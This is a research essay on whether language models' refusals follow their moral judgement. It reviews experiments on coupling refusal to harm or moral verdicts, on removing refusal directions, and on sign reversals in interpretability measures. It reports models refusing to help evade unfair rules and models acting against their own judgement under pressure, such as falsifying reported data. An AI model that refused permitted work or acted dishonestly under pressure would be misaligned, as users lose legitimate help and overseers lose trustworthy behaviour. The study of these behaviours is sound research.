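Harm and moral judgement usually favour the same reply, so it is hard to tell from ordinary harmful requests which one drives refusal. Requests to break unfair rules make this easier to tell. A model that refuses because rule-breaking resembles misconduct should refuse to help break both fair and unfair rules, while a model that refuses because the conduct is wrong should help more often when the rule is unfair.

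In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) built a test of this kind. They used a language model to generate 1,290 requests for help evading rules imposed by bodies such as governments, employers, schools and landlords. Some requests involved fair rules and served as controls. In the others, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. For example, one user wants to get around a housing policy that discriminates against families.

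They sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. The models failed to help in 75.4% of the cases in which the rule did not deserve obedience. This figure includes replies that offered sympathy or suggested a formal complaint without helping with the request, so it is broader than the refusal rates in the experiments on model internals. After excluding requests that called for information that could be dangerous in other hands, the models still declined 59.6% of the rest.

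The researchers call this pattern blind refusal, meaning that the models refuse without regard to whether the rule is defensible. The name overstates the result, because the models were almost six times as likely to help with requests to evade indefensible rules (24.6%) as with requests to evade fair ones (4.2%). However, whether the rule was defensible changed the outcome in only a minority of cases.

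The stronger evidence against a link comes from what the models wrote. A reply counted as engaging with the problem if it considered whether the rule deserved obedience. The models did this in 57.5% of the cases with indefensible rules, and in 56.5% of those cases where they refused to help. We can calculate from these figures that they helped about 26% of the time when they considered the question and about 23% of the time when they did not, so considering it made very little difference to whether they helped.

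Pattison and colleagues conclude that refusal is "decoupled" from the models' capacity for moral reasoning. Their measure does not quite support this, because a reply could engage with the question and decide that the rule was fair. The language model that graded the replies also marked them as engaged more often than human reviewers did, which would make the two groups look more alike. A better comparison would separate replies that call the rule unjust from those that defend it within each model, since help rates ranged from 7.7% for a small GPT-5.4 model to 58.0% for Grok 4. Grok 4 also helped with a third of the requests to evade fair rules, so its higher rate mostly reflects a greater willingness to help in general.

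Lazar's later essay, *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, distinguishes between recognising moral reasons and acting on them. He suggests that developers train models to follow rules themselves and that this training spills over into enforcing rules on users. If he is right, safety training taught models to refuse requests that involve breaking rules, often despite their own assessment of the particular rule.

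A refusal to help break an unjust rule may also rest on a different moral judgement. A model might agree that a landlord's rule is unfair but object to the deception needed to evade it, or doubt a story it has heard from only one side. The researchers screened out cases where the method of evasion gave an obvious independent reason to refuse, but their grader still found that about 70% of the unhelpful replies mentioned a separate harm, a figure they suspect is too high. Even so, the result leaves open whether these models ignored their moral judgement or acted on one the test did not measure.

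## Training the link into a model: forced-coupling experiments

In forced coupling, a researcher takes a model whose refusals do not follow its moral judgement, trains it so that they do, and compares it with the stock model. No published experiment seems to have trained a model this way, so the design below is a proposal. It starts from Reblitz-Richardson's suggestion to train the attention heads that write the refusal signal to use the moral directions that judgement already uses. In Olmo 3, patching more moral directions had a growing effect on judgement, while the effect on refusal levelled off.

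He leaves open whether this would make refusal more robust and what the model would lose. His measurements suggest that it would be hard to do by editing a few heads. The leading head accounts for only about 12% of the heads' specific contribution to the refusal signal, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. Training the whole model on examples would probably be easier.

### A proposed experiment

The experimenter first needs requests on which the model's verdict and its reply disagree, and these should be common for some subjects. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that models recognised a harm as wrong and still gave guidance in 79% of cases about surveillance, compared with 4% of cases about trafficking.

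To collect verdicts, the experimenter would ask the stock model whether helping with a request is wrong, then send the request itself in a separate conversation, as Gondil did. Asking several times and dropping requests with unstable verdicts would remove some of the noise. Each training example would then pair a request with a refusal if the model judged helping wrong, or with an answer if it judged helping acceptable.

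If every request the model labels as wrong is also dangerous, the model can learn to refuse based on danger alone. The training examples therefore need to include wrong requests that carry little danger, such as a request for a cover letter that claims a fake degree, and acceptable requests that mention danger, such as a parent asking which cleaning products are poisonous.

Even with a good training mix, the model could learn to refuse based on the words of the request, without using its moral verdict. To test for this, the experimenter has to change the verdict and check whether the refusal changes too. One way is to repeat the interchange patching. If the training worked, the share of the refusal effect carried by 16 moral directions in Olmo 3 should rise from 0.24 towards 0.66, the share of the judgement effect they carry. Another way is to teach both the trained model and the stock model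 a new moral view through statements alone, such as that ghostwriting is dishonest, and then ask each for a ghostwritten speech. If only the trained model starts declining, its refusals probably depend on its verdicts.

The experimenter should also collect the verdicts again after training. If the model had learned to judge every request it refuses as wrong, its verdicts and refusals would agree perfectly, but the verdicts would depend on the refusals, the reverse of the intended link.

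### What a successful experiment would establish

A successful experiment would show that training can produce the link, but not that the link was absent before, because training can add a second mechanism to a model that already has one. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that deliberately builds redundant refusal mechanisms by repeatedly disabling every refusal direction found so far and training the model to refuse without them. A failed experiment would also be hard to interpret, since the cause might be too few examples or poor training settings.

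Claiming that the stock model lacks the link requires measuring that model and stating the smallest effect the measurement could detect. With his original 23 pairs of requests, Reblitz-Richardson expected to reliably detect an effect on refusal only if it was at least 29% of the full patch's effect, so he could have missed a weaker link. He found that moral content other than harm had 16% of the full effect, so the stock Olmo 3 may well have a weak link already. Refusal counts are also limited, because a model that refuses none of 100 requests could still have a true refusal rate of 3%.

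Forced coupling may be most useful for helping with this problem. An experimenter could save copies of the model during training, as the link gets stronger, and run the patching test on each. The weakest link the test detects gives a practical detection limit. If the test detects a weak trained link but finds nothing in the stock model, the stock model's null result becomes much more convincing.

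### Controls

Fine-tuning on refusals might change how refusal works regardless of what the examples contain. To check this, the experimenter can train another copy of the model on the same requests, with the verdicts shuffled at random among requests of similar harm. The number of refusals stays the same, but the verdicts no longer depend on right and wrong beyond harm. If moral content affects refusal as much in this copy as in the one trained on the original verdicts, those verdicts did not cause the effect.

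Another copy would learn to refuse based on an irrelevant concept, such as whether the request is about plants. This should be possible, because Labunets trained a chat model to refuse harmless chemistry questions. If a model learns to refuse questions about plants as quickly as it learns to refuse what it judges wrong, fast learning is no evidence of an earlier connection between judgement and refusal. The two concepts should be equally easy to read from the model's activations, or the comparison will mostly measure that difference.

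The test requests should also include kinds of wrongdoing that were missing from training. For instance, an experimenter could train on fraud and lying and test on harassment and cruelty to animals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the harmful part of harmful training requests, leaving phrases such as ordinary pleas for help. Safety-trained models often refused these harmless remainders, and rewording them to be less like the training requests reduced refusals. A model can therefore seem to have learned a moral rule when it is partly reacting to familiar phrases.

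Finally, the experimenter should run the same training on a base model and its aligned version. The base model would first need some instruction training without refusals, so that it answers as an assistant. Otherwise it might learn slowly only because the format is unfamiliar. The training recipe must be identical for both, since *Principled Under Pressure* reports that two recipes applied to the same Llama 3.1 weights produced models that differed in whether they acted against their own judgement.

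### Learning speed and generalisation

The three views of safety fine-tuning suggest different results from these comparisons. The predictions in this table are inferences from these views and assume the base model already answers as an assistant.

| Comparison | Base model already refuses | Training builds a new mechanism | Training connects old parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model: does it learn to refuse wrong requests faster than requests about plants? | Yes | No | No |
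| Does the base model learn to refuse requests about plants more slowly than the aligned model? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the base model refuse new kinds of wrongdoing? | Yes, after a few examples | At first only if they resemble the training requests | Yes, once the link has formed |

The middle row separates the view that training builds a new mechanism from the other two views. No version of the model has a link between plants and refusal, so any advantage for the aligned model should come from its existing refusal mechanism. The top row separates the claim that base models already refuse from the intermediate view, in which the base model would have to learn either link from scratch.

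These predictions are tentative. People in ordinary text often decline to do things they consider wrong and seldom decline to discuss plants, so pretraining could make the moral link easier to learn even if that link has no effect on the base model's replies. Learning speed also depends on details such as the size of each update. A difference in learning speed would be informative if it were large and held up in several models, but not if it were small.

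### Tying harm to refusal directly

The nearest published experiment ties refusal to harm rather than to moral judgement. In *HARC*, the researchers fine-tuned the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with an extra training loss. For a harmful request, the loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine between the activation at the last token of the request and the harm direction, p_ref is the cosine between the activation at the template token and the refusal direction, and m is the target for both. The loss is zero once both cosines reach m. For a harmless request, the loss penalises either cosine if it is above zero. The researchers applied the same loss to the first 32 tokens of the reply because they had found that activations could register harm during a reply even when they had not during the request.

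The training made both models much more resistant to jailbreaks. It also made them refuse fewer of the harmless questions in XSTest. The trained Llama model refused 3.5% of them, compared with 10.9% for the stock model and 23.9% for a Llama model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. For Qwen, the figures were 2.6%, 9.1% and 33.9%.

Using the same data for both methods was a good choice, but it does not isolate the effect of the coupling loss. The *HARC* models were also trained with a loss term that kept their replies to harmless requests close to the stock model's, and the researchers gave this term the most weight. Ordinary fine-tuning had no such term, which could explain much of the difference in false refusals.

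It is also unclear whether the training made refusal depend on harm. The loss adds its two parts together, so a model can satisfy it by raising each cosine separately, with no causal connection between them. The harm and refusal directions did become more similar in the late layers that the researchers trained, but similar directions can still work independently. Comparing the effect of patching the harm component before and after training would be a better test. To require this dependence, an experimenter could patch moral content between matched requests during training and penalise the model whenever its refusal did not change accordingly.

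The researchers write that their method "amplifies and binds an existing recognition signal". It helped least with harmful requests that the models' activations hardly distinguished from harmless ones, as one would expect if the training needs some representation of harm. But they started only from instruct models, which had already learned to refuse, so their results do not show whether safety training first created the link. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a similar loss, which pushes harmful requests towards the refusal direction and harmless ones away from it, but it does not involve moral verdicts, so it does not answer that question either.

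### Teaching moral views without moral refusals

An experimenter can also change what a model says is wrong, without training it to refuse on moral grounds, and see whether its refusals change too. 1a3orn (2025), in *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training*, tried this with a 12-billion-parameter Mistral base model. The training set had 6,000 questions with answers. Of the answers, 45% were ordinary factual ones, 45% were from a Catholic point of view and included no refusals, and 10% were refusals for reasons unrelated to morality, such as the question being gibberish or needing live information.

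The trained model refused 80% of about 40 requests that conflicted with Catholic teaching, such as one for arguments in favour of abortion. It refused 8% of 40 requests meant to be unrelated to Catholicism. When 1a3orn left the non-moral refusals out of the training set, the model refused 17% of the requests that conflicted with Catholic teaching and gave evasive or partial answers to another 17%.

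These results fit the intermediate view quite well. The model had learned a moral outlook and a way of declining, and it combined them without being shown how. However, the fine-tuning supplied the non-moral refusals, so the experiment does not show that pretraining had produced a refusal component. The large drop without those refusals suggests that this base model could not easily refuse as an assistant until it had seen some examples.

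The base model's pretraining data probably also included many accounts of Catholics refusing to do things, and the model might simply have been imitating them. To reduce this problem, 1a3orn invented a religion, Gramenism, whose followers worship grass and condemn growing or eating a single crop. Because the religion was new, the pretraining data could not have contained a Gramenist refusing a request. After training on about 12,000 examples in the same proportions, the model refused about 60% of requests that went against the religion, including one for help planting a lawn with a single kind of grass.

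When asked for a recipe for single-grain bread, which the religion forbids, the model mistakenly provided one and explained that such bread honours "the divine unity of one grain". It had the doctrine backwards, and its reply followed the mistaken version. We would expect this kind of error if refusals depend on moral verdicts. To test this properly, we would need to ask the model separately whether each act was wrong and compare those answers with its refusals.

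The evidence is preliminary, as 1a3orn acknowledges. Another language model graded the replies, and the test sets were small. In some of the Gramenist refusals, the model declined to explain why the religion is "dumb", which a follower of almost any religion might do without consulting a moral rule. The most useful control to add would be a model trained on the ordinary answers and the non-moral refusals, with no religion. Without it, we do not know how many of the test requests the model would have refused anyway.

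Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, also separated moral explanation from refusal, but within the replies to harmful requests. They fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. They kept the requests the same and varied whether the replies contained a stock refusal, an explanation of what was wrong with the request, or both. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with a range where two test sets differed.

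| Replies in the safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests with alarming words answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 2–3% | 44–48% |
| Refusal and explanation | 2% | 39–41% |
| Explanation only | 2–6% | 60–71% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 4–5% | 72–80% |

Training on explanations without a refusal was almost as good at stopping the model from helping with harmful requests, and it caused far fewer false refusals. This may be because learning the reasons teaches the model to judge requests better, but the model could also have learned to withhold help by imitation, since the explanations themselves withheld it. 1a3orn's experiment is a better test of whether refusal follows from a moral view, because its moral examples did not include unanswered requests.

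Kim and Kim also found that when they moved the stock refusal from the beginning of the reply to the end, the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered rose from 39% to 60%. This fits Labunets's argument that identical opening words push the activations for very different requests in the same direction. The refusals in a forced-coupling experiment should therefore begin in varied ways, or the model may learn a crude refusal signal that depends less on moral content than it could.

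With 256 safety examples, a base model in this study learned to withhold help from nearly all the harmful requests in the tests. The speed of learning is harder to interpret because Kim and Kim had no irrelevant concept for comparison. It looks quick, which would fit the view that base models already have most of what they need, but a base model might learn to refuse questions about plants from 256 examples too.

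### Moral rewards

Reinforcement learning is another way to link moral content to behaviour. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained instruct models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. In one version, a judge model scored the player's moral reasoning, and that score formed part of the player's reward. Singh then gave the models 205 stories with four possible actions each, and measured how much less ethical their choices became when a prompt told them to adopt an amoral persona, so lower scores are better.

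| Training of Gemma 2 27B | Average increase in unethical choices |
|---|---|
| None | 0.175 |
| Random reward | 0.168 |
| Reward for cooperating morally | 0.045 |
| Reward for moral reasoning | 0.030 |

The random reward covered the same range as the judge's scores, and the model trained with it also saw amoral personas. This makes it close to the shuffled-verdict control, and training in general is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement from the reasoning reward. However, a judge that scored some other quality of the reasoning might have helped too, so moral content may not have been essential. The improvement after the reward for cooperating is harder to explain. It was nearly as large, even though Gemma already cooperated in over 95% of rounds and the reward would therefore have applied to only 10 of 3,040 replies. Singh acknowledges that the study lacks a similarly rare non-moral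 reward for comparison.

Singh reproduced much of the effect by adding a single direction to the untrained model at layer 21. The direction was a difference in activations that involved the model trained on moral reasoning. Adding it lowered the average increase in unethical choices from 0.173 to 0.054, which is 83% of the improvement from full training. The direction worked far less well when the persona was a named fictional character, so the training must have changed something else as well. The result shows that a single direction can produce much of a trained change in moral behaviour, but this direction could represent resistance to instructions from a persona rather than moral judgement.

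The model's verdicts became less accurate while its choices under pressure became more ethical, which is a more direct reason to doubt that the training strengthened a link from judgement to action. Accuracy on 200 moral questions from the ETHICS set fell by about 11 percentage points, from 78%, and Singh found that the drop came from changed answers, not garbled ones. A forced-coupling experiment therefore has to collect the verdicts again after training. The study also measured choices in stories rather than refusals, and its "untrained" model was an instruct model without the extra training, so its results don't cover base models.

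### Moral and safety data in pretraining

Developers can try to build the link even earlier, during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* and *Beyond Safe Data* added refusals or reflections on safety to pretraining text. They are the closest experiments to forced coupling from the start of training.

The reasons given with refusals in *Safety Pretraining* have the same problem as the explanations in Kim and Kim's study, because a model could learn to decline harmful requests directly and learn the reasons only as part of the wording. To test whether learning the reasons links moral judgement to refusal, researchers could pretrain two small models, one on refusals with their proper reasons and one on the same refusals with the reasons shuffled between requests. They could then teach both models a new moral view using no examples of refusal, as 1a3orn did, and measure how often each refuses in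 line with it. If the reasons do create a link, the model trained on the proper reasons should do so more often.

A link learned early might also fade. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that further training on helpfulness or coding weakened compassionate values that models had acquired in midtraining. The size of the effect depended on the subject of the later training. Reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts weakened the values more than supervised fine-tuning on over three times as much data. The study measured moral reasoning in replies, not refusal, but forced coupling could be just as fragile. If ordinary helpfulness training can remove a link between judgement and refusal, a stock model that lacks the link may have had it earlier in training.

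## What a reversed sign means

Suppose the cosine between a moral judgement direction and the refusal direction is −0.2 in a base model and +0.2 in its aligned version. This change of sign is not enough to show that alignment training created the relation between judging and refusing. The same holds if the value in a forced-coupling experiment is negative in the stock model and positive in the trained model.

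A reversed sign has four possible explanations. The experimenter may have labelled a direction the opposite way round in one of the models. Both values may be noise around zero. The experimenter may have tested the two models in different formats. Or training may have reversed the relation. Even in that last case, training would not have created the relation, which already existed with the opposite sign. If training had created it, the earlier value should be close to zero.

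It is hard to find a published case where the relation between moral judgement and refusal changes sign from a base model to its aligned version, and there may not be one yet. Several related measurements do change sign, but most of these changes have a more ordinary explanation than a real reversal.

### Labels

The sign of a cosine depends on which average the experimenter subtracts from which. Suppose a model refuses whatever it disapproves of. If its judgement direction runs from disapproval to approval, the cosine with refusal should be negative. If the experimenter reverses the subtraction, the cosine should be positive, even though the model hasn't changed.

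Some methods, such as principal component analysis, do not fix the sign. This method finds the axis along which activations vary most, but either end of that axis can count as positive, so the software may choose opposite ends in two checkpoints. People and models also make labelling mistakes. In *Principled Under Pressure*, a second language model checked the labels on the test scenarios and found three in which the acceptable and unacceptable options seemed to be swapped. Three swapped scenarios out of several hundred would hardly affect the results, but a script that swapped all the labels would reverse every result.

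The meaning of a label can also change between checkpoints. If an experimenter sorts replies by whether they begin with "No", that word may express a judgement in the base model but begin a refusal in the aligned one. The reply-inversion task has the same ambiguity.

The transfer coefficient R from the interchange experiments avoids part of this problem because, unlike a cosine, it doesn't change when the direction is reversed. R is one effect along a direction divided by another effect along the same direction, and reversing the direction changes the sign of both.

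### Noise in a narrow channel

Near zero, a sign carries very little information. How near is too near depends on how many dimensions the activations really use, which Reblitz-Richardson measures with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one of their main axes. Four axes with equal variance give a participation ratio of 4. If one axis has a variance of 9 and the other three have a variance of 1, the ratio is 144/84, or about 1.7, because most of the variation lies along a single axis.

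The ratio also gives a rough size for the cosines expected by chance. For two random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations, the squared dot product averages Σ λ² and the squared length of each averages Σ λ. Their squared cosine is therefore about Σ λ² / (Σ λ)², or 1/PR, and the standard deviation of the cosine is about 1/√PR.

At the last template token in Olmo 3, the participation ratio is 14.7, so random cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.26. The values −0.2 and +0.2 are each less than one standard deviation from zero. Two unrelated random cosines have opposite signs half the time, and about one pair in ten has opposite signs with both values at least 0.2 from zero. Anyone who tests several layers in several models should expect to find a flip like this by chance.

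Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 have even narrower channels at this token, with standard deviations of about 0.31 and 0.34. In all three aligned models, the refusal–judgement cosine is within one standard deviation of zero, so a base-model cosine of −0.10 would not be evidence of a reversal in any of them.

The problem can be much worse when one coordinate has far more variance than the rest. In the activations that Reblitz-Richardson used for moral directions in Qwen2.5, the participation ratio was only 1.0, and the 95th percentile of random cosines was 0.995. Almost any two directions there point in nearly the same or nearly opposite ways, so a cosine could go from −0.9 to +0.9 by chance. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raised the participation ratio to 39.

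A small number of test items can also produce a reversed sign. Reblitz-Richardson compared Olmo 3's internal representation of moral scenarios with the judgements it gave, using the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Phi was −0.19 after supervised fine-tuning, +0.02 after preference optimisation and +0.05 in the finished instruct model. This is a published example of a sign change across alignment training, but it relates two measures of moral judgement rather than moral judgement and refusal.

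The negative correlation is also probably too small to interpret. The agreement rates behind these figures were 37.5%, 47.9% and 50.0%, which match 18, 23 and 24 out of 48 scenarios. With 48 scenarios, phi would have a standard error of about 0.14 if the two measures were unrelated, so even −0.19 is not clearly below zero. Reblitz-Richardson concludes only that alignment raised the agreement a little.

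### Judging and acting

Reblitz-Richardson's *Principled Under Pressure* (October 2026) gives the best example of a sign that depends on the test format. It tests whether models act against their own moral judgement. It measures action rather than refusal, because the model chooses how to behave inside a story and no user asks it for help with anything harmful.

The main set has 248 scenarios with five kinds of pressure: to finish a task dishonestly, to give in when a user objects, to take a forbidden shortcut, to favour one's own group, or to succeed at a third party's expense. In one, Dana works in a hospital office and has to report the average emergency waiting time. It is 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus for an average below 30, and the bonus pays for her job. She can report 38 minutes, change the records to show 29, or ask for more time.

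The model judges and acts in separate calls. For the judgement, it reads about Dana in the third person, reasons in writing and says which option is right. For the action, which is run 32 times, it reads "You are Dana" and replies with only the letter of an option. Olmo 3 judged that Dana should report 38 minutes, but as Dana it reported 29 minutes in 20 of the 32 runs.

Each scenario also has a twin without the pressure, in which sentences about office equipment replace the ones about the bonus and the job. The twin is necessary because the judgement follows written reasoning and the action does not, which could produce a gap even with nothing at stake. The effect of the pressure is the difference between the two gaps:

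E = (p_act − p_judge) − (p_act,twin − p_judge,twin)

The probability the model gives to the unacceptable option is p. Under pressure, Olmo 3's average p was 0.44 when acting and 0.26 when judging, a gap of 0.18. Without pressure, the averages were 0.28 and 0.16, a gap of 0.12. E, the difference between the two gaps, was 0.054 when calculated from unrounded figures, with a 95% interval from 0.021 to 0.086.

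By majority vote over the 32 runs, Olmo 3 acted against its judgement in 19% of scenarios, compared with 10% of the twins and 58% when a system prompt ordered it to take the unacceptable option. Reblitz-Richardson selected the 136 scenarios behind the 19%, some of them variants of the main 248, because the model's actions in them were mixed or went against its judgement, so the figure does not describe the whole set. On the majority measure, the effect of pressure has an interval from 0.00 to 0.19, so the evidence for that effect comes mainly from the probabilities.

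Unstable judgements could also create a false gap, and rewording the question changed Olmo 3's preferred option in 30% of cases. But when Reblitz-Richardson kept only the scenarios in which Olmo 3 chose the same option for all four wordings, E rose to 0.079. If instability caused the gap, we would expect E to fall.

If harm affected Olmo 3's actions as it seems to affect its refusals, the gap would be smallest in the scenarios where the unacceptable option hurts someone. The gap was not smallest there, but the comparison could have detected only a very large difference.

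### The same model in two formats

A base model has no chat template, so Reblitz-Richardson gave the Olmo 3 base model each scenario as plain text, ending just before the letter of an option. He gave the instruct model the same text so that he could compare the two directly.

Without pressure, the gap between acting and judging was +0.024 in the base model and −0.038 in the instruct model, and neither interval included zero. Alignment training appears to have reversed the sign. The base model leaned towards the unacceptable option when it acted, while the instruct model seemed more cautious when acting than when judging.

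The flip disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson put the instruct model back in its chat template, where the gap was +0.055 (0.034 to 0.076). That figure comes from the 136 selected scenarios, while the −0.038 comes from a different set, so the choice of scenarios could explain part of the difference. But on 586 scenarios that he had not selected based on any model's actions, the gap in the template was still +0.039.

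An earlier Olmo 3 checkpoint, taken after supervised fine-tuning, provides a cleaner comparison. On the same 310 scenarios, its gap was −0.019 in plain text and +0.033 in the template. The weights were also the same, so the format must have reversed the sign.

It is not clear why plain text has this effect. In 155 of 397 scenarios, the instruct model gave less than half its probability to the option letters and much of the rest to the marker that ends a chat turn, which suggests that it was not treating the text as a question to answer. Reblitz-Richardson excluded those scenarios, but the unfamiliar format could still have distorted the model's answers in the others.

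The distortion depends on how the developer trained the model. Reblitz-Richardson reports that leaving out the template reversed the sign for both models from the Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, but not for Meta's Llama 3.1. The institute made Tulu 3 by post-training the Llama 3.1 base model. For Tulu 3, he gives only the size of the shift, between −0.015 and −0.024 at its three checkpoints, which is smaller than Olmo 3's −0.052. The shift in Meta's model was −0.002, with an interval that includes zero.

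These results also weaken the earlier finding that Olmo 3's base model acts less ethically than it judges, because that finding relies on plain text. Reblitz-Richardson presents the finding as a description of the base model in that format, not as a valid "before" measurement.

### Same weights, different post-training

The effect of pressure, E, varied between models, even when they started from the same weights.

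| Model | E in the base model, plain text | E in the aligned model, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.017 (0.012 to 0.022) | 0.018 (0.008 to 0.029) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's post-training | 0.000 (−0.003 to 0.003) | 0.028 (0.020 to 0.036) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 post-training | 0.000 (same base model) | 0.001 (−0.007 to 0.010) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.011 (0.007 to 0.016) | −0.008 (−0.023 to 0.009) |
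| GPT-OSS 20B, without reasoning | no public base model | −0.001 (−0.011 to 0.008) |

Qwen's change from a positive to a negative value is weak evidence of a reversal, because the aligned value is not distinguishable from zero and the format changed along with the model. Tulu 3's value also changes sign, from −0.003 after supervised fine-tuning to +0.003 after preference optimisation, but neither value is distinguishable from zero.

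The comparison between Meta's model and Tulu 3 is much stronger, because it does not depend on the base-model figures. Each aligned model used its own template on the same 586 scenarios, and E was 0.027 higher in Meta's model than in Tulu 3 (0.017 to 0.037). Both models changed their choices substantially when a system prompt ordered the unacceptable action, so the test could have detected a large effect in Tulu 3. Post-training therefore affects whether a model acts against its own judgement under pressure. Meta and the institute used different data, methods and templates, and the study does not show which of these mattered.

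Reblitz-Richardson also asked Olmo 3 and Meta's Llama to reason about what was at stake before acting. This lowered the probability of the unacceptable option by 0.35 in Llama and 0.077 in Olmo 3, compared with restating the situation in a similar number of words. Olmo 3's reasoning usually ran out of space before it finished. The effect was smaller on the twins without pressure.

In almost all these scenarios, the acceptable option both followed the rule and did less harm. Reblitz-Richardson therefore had two language models write more scenarios and kept 264 in which following a written approval procedure would let someone come to harm, while breaking it openly would protect them. Reasoning still moved Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS towards the rule. GPT-OSS chose the protective option in 140 of 258 scenarios without reasoning and in 65 with it. Llama moved mainly towards contacting the person who could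 approve an exception, which followed the rule but came too late to prevent the harm.

For Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, the effect of reasoning changes sign between the two sets of scenarios when actions are scored by harm, but not when they are scored by rule-following. The models' choices are the same in both analyses.

### When removing refusal adds refusals

The effect of an intervention can also have the opposite sign from the one expected. Reblitz-Richardson projected several directions out of Olmo 3's residual stream at layer 16 for every token while the model replied to 100 harmful requests and answered 120 moral questions.

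| Direction removed | Refusal rate | Judgement accuracy | Answered → refused | Refused → answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.742 | – | – |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.750 | 33 | 17 |
| Judgement | 0.74 | 0.758 | 12 | 0 |
| Persona | 0.63 | 0.725 | 1 | 0 |
| Five random directions | 0.62 each | 0.733 to 0.750 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the refusal direction raised refusals from 62% to 78%, when it should have lowered them. Removing random directions changed no decisions, so the rise was not a general effect of disturbing the model. The replies were also coherent, and all 33 new refusals were well formed. The 17 new answers were "Certainly, however" replies that redirected the user, so some of them may have given little real help.

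The method matters, because removing Olmo 3's refusal direction from the weights at one layer had reduced its refusals to zero on a similar test. Editing the weights stops that layer from adding anything along the direction, while projecting the direction out of the residual stream also erases what earlier layers added. The two experiments also used different layers. Reblitz-Richardson treats the two methods as separate interventions and bases his claims about removing refusal only on the weight edit.

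The rise may have occurred because projection sets the component along a direction to zero, which may not be a neutral value. He does not test this explanation. Suppose refused requests average +1 along the refusal direction and answered ones average −3. Setting every request to zero moves a typical refused request one unit away from refusal but moves a typical answered request three units towards it. Some refused requests would then be answered and some answered ones refused, but refusals would rise overall, as they did here. Setting the component halfway between the averages, at −1 in this example, would test the explanation.

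The judgement result is even harder to interpret. Removing the judgement direction from Olmo 3 raised refusals by 12 percentage points more than removing random directions did, with an interval from 6 to 19. But the model still answered the moral questions as accurately as before, so removing the direction had not removed its ability to judge. The increase therefore doesn't show that moral judgement normally restrains refusal in Olmo 3.

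Reblitz-Richardson is cautious about this result. He writes that judgement may contribute to refusal, or that the judgement direction may just be another direction close to the refusal mechanism. He suggests checking whether the 12 requests that switched were the ones the model was already closest to refusing. If so, a small push of almost any relevant kind might have been enough to switch them. He has not run that check, and he still treats the interchange experiments as his main causal evidence.

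### Strength and layer

In Llama 3.1, a steering effect changed sign when Reblitz-Richardson improved his controls. At first, adding the harm direction flipped 23% of the model's replies about whether a request was harmful. He then repeated the experiment with harm and random vectors of the same length. This time, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed the model towards answering "safe", the opposite of what it should do.

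A long enough vector may change the model's answers whatever it represents. This could explain the original 23%, since that run had no random vectors for comparison. The push towards "safe" is not good evidence of a reversed relation either, since it changed no answers. Reblitz-Richardson no longer counts the Llama result as causal evidence and relies instead on the larger effect in Qwen2.5 14B.

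The choice of layer can reverse a sign as well. To compare the effects of adding harmful content to a request and removing it, Reblitz-Richardson calculated

A = (|adding| − |removing|) / (|adding| + |removing|)

so that A is positive when adding harmful content changes the refusal measure more. In Llama 3.1, A was +0.82 at layer 16 and −0.28 at layer 12. The model had not changed, but a patch at layer 16 comes too late for removing harmful content to make much difference. The interval at layer 12 runs from −0.47 to +0.03, so it is not even certain that A was negative there. If an experimenter compared two checkpoints at the same layer, and training had made the decision happen earlier in one of them, the result could look like a reversed relation.

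### A real reversal

Training can reverse moral tendencies, at least in what models write about their values. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) gave a questionnaire about moral values to models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning. Those fine-tuned on trivia tended towards the opposite moral pole from the same models before fine-tuning and after realignment. The differences were significant and consistent across model sizes.

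The sign change is more convincing because further training reversed it. Noise would be unlikely to produce the same change and recovery in models of several sizes. The results were weaker for models fine-tuned on code. Their average questionnaire score was −0.17 before the misaligned training, −0.29 after it and −0.12 after realignment, so its sign never changed. The study measured questionnaire answers, so it does not establish whether refusals changed in the same way.

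For refusal, a real reversal would require a base model that helps more readily with requests it judges wrong. The base models that researchers have tested with an assistant label refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones, so a negative cosine in one of these models would be a reason to suspect the measurement. A real reversal is still conceivable, because web pages about fraud often explain it at length, while a reply to an ordinary question may well be "Sorry, I don't know". Moral judgements that have little to do with harm are a more open question, because the refusal counts in base models compare only harmful and harmless requests.

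### Checks before interpreting a flip

An experimenter can rule out a labelling error by setting the sign of each direction by its effect on behaviour, separately in each model. Adding the refusal direction should make the model refuse more, and adding the disapproval direction should make it call an ordinary act wrong. If either test fails in the base model, the sign of the cosine between the two directions has no clear meaning in that model.

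The experimenter should also check the effect of format by testing the aligned model both in its chat template and in the plain text used for the base model. If the sign differs between the two formats, as it did in Olmo 3, the comparison with the base model is not informative. If the sign is the same, the format is less likely to explain the reversal, although the base model could still misunderstand the task.

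A reversed sign could be noise unless one cosine falls below its null range and the other above its own. With about 15 effective dimensions, that means below roughly −0.5 and above roughly +0.5. A confidence interval for the difference is not enough, because both cosines could still have the same sign or be too close to zero. Smaller cosines would be informative if measured at the words of the request, where activations vary along more dimensions.

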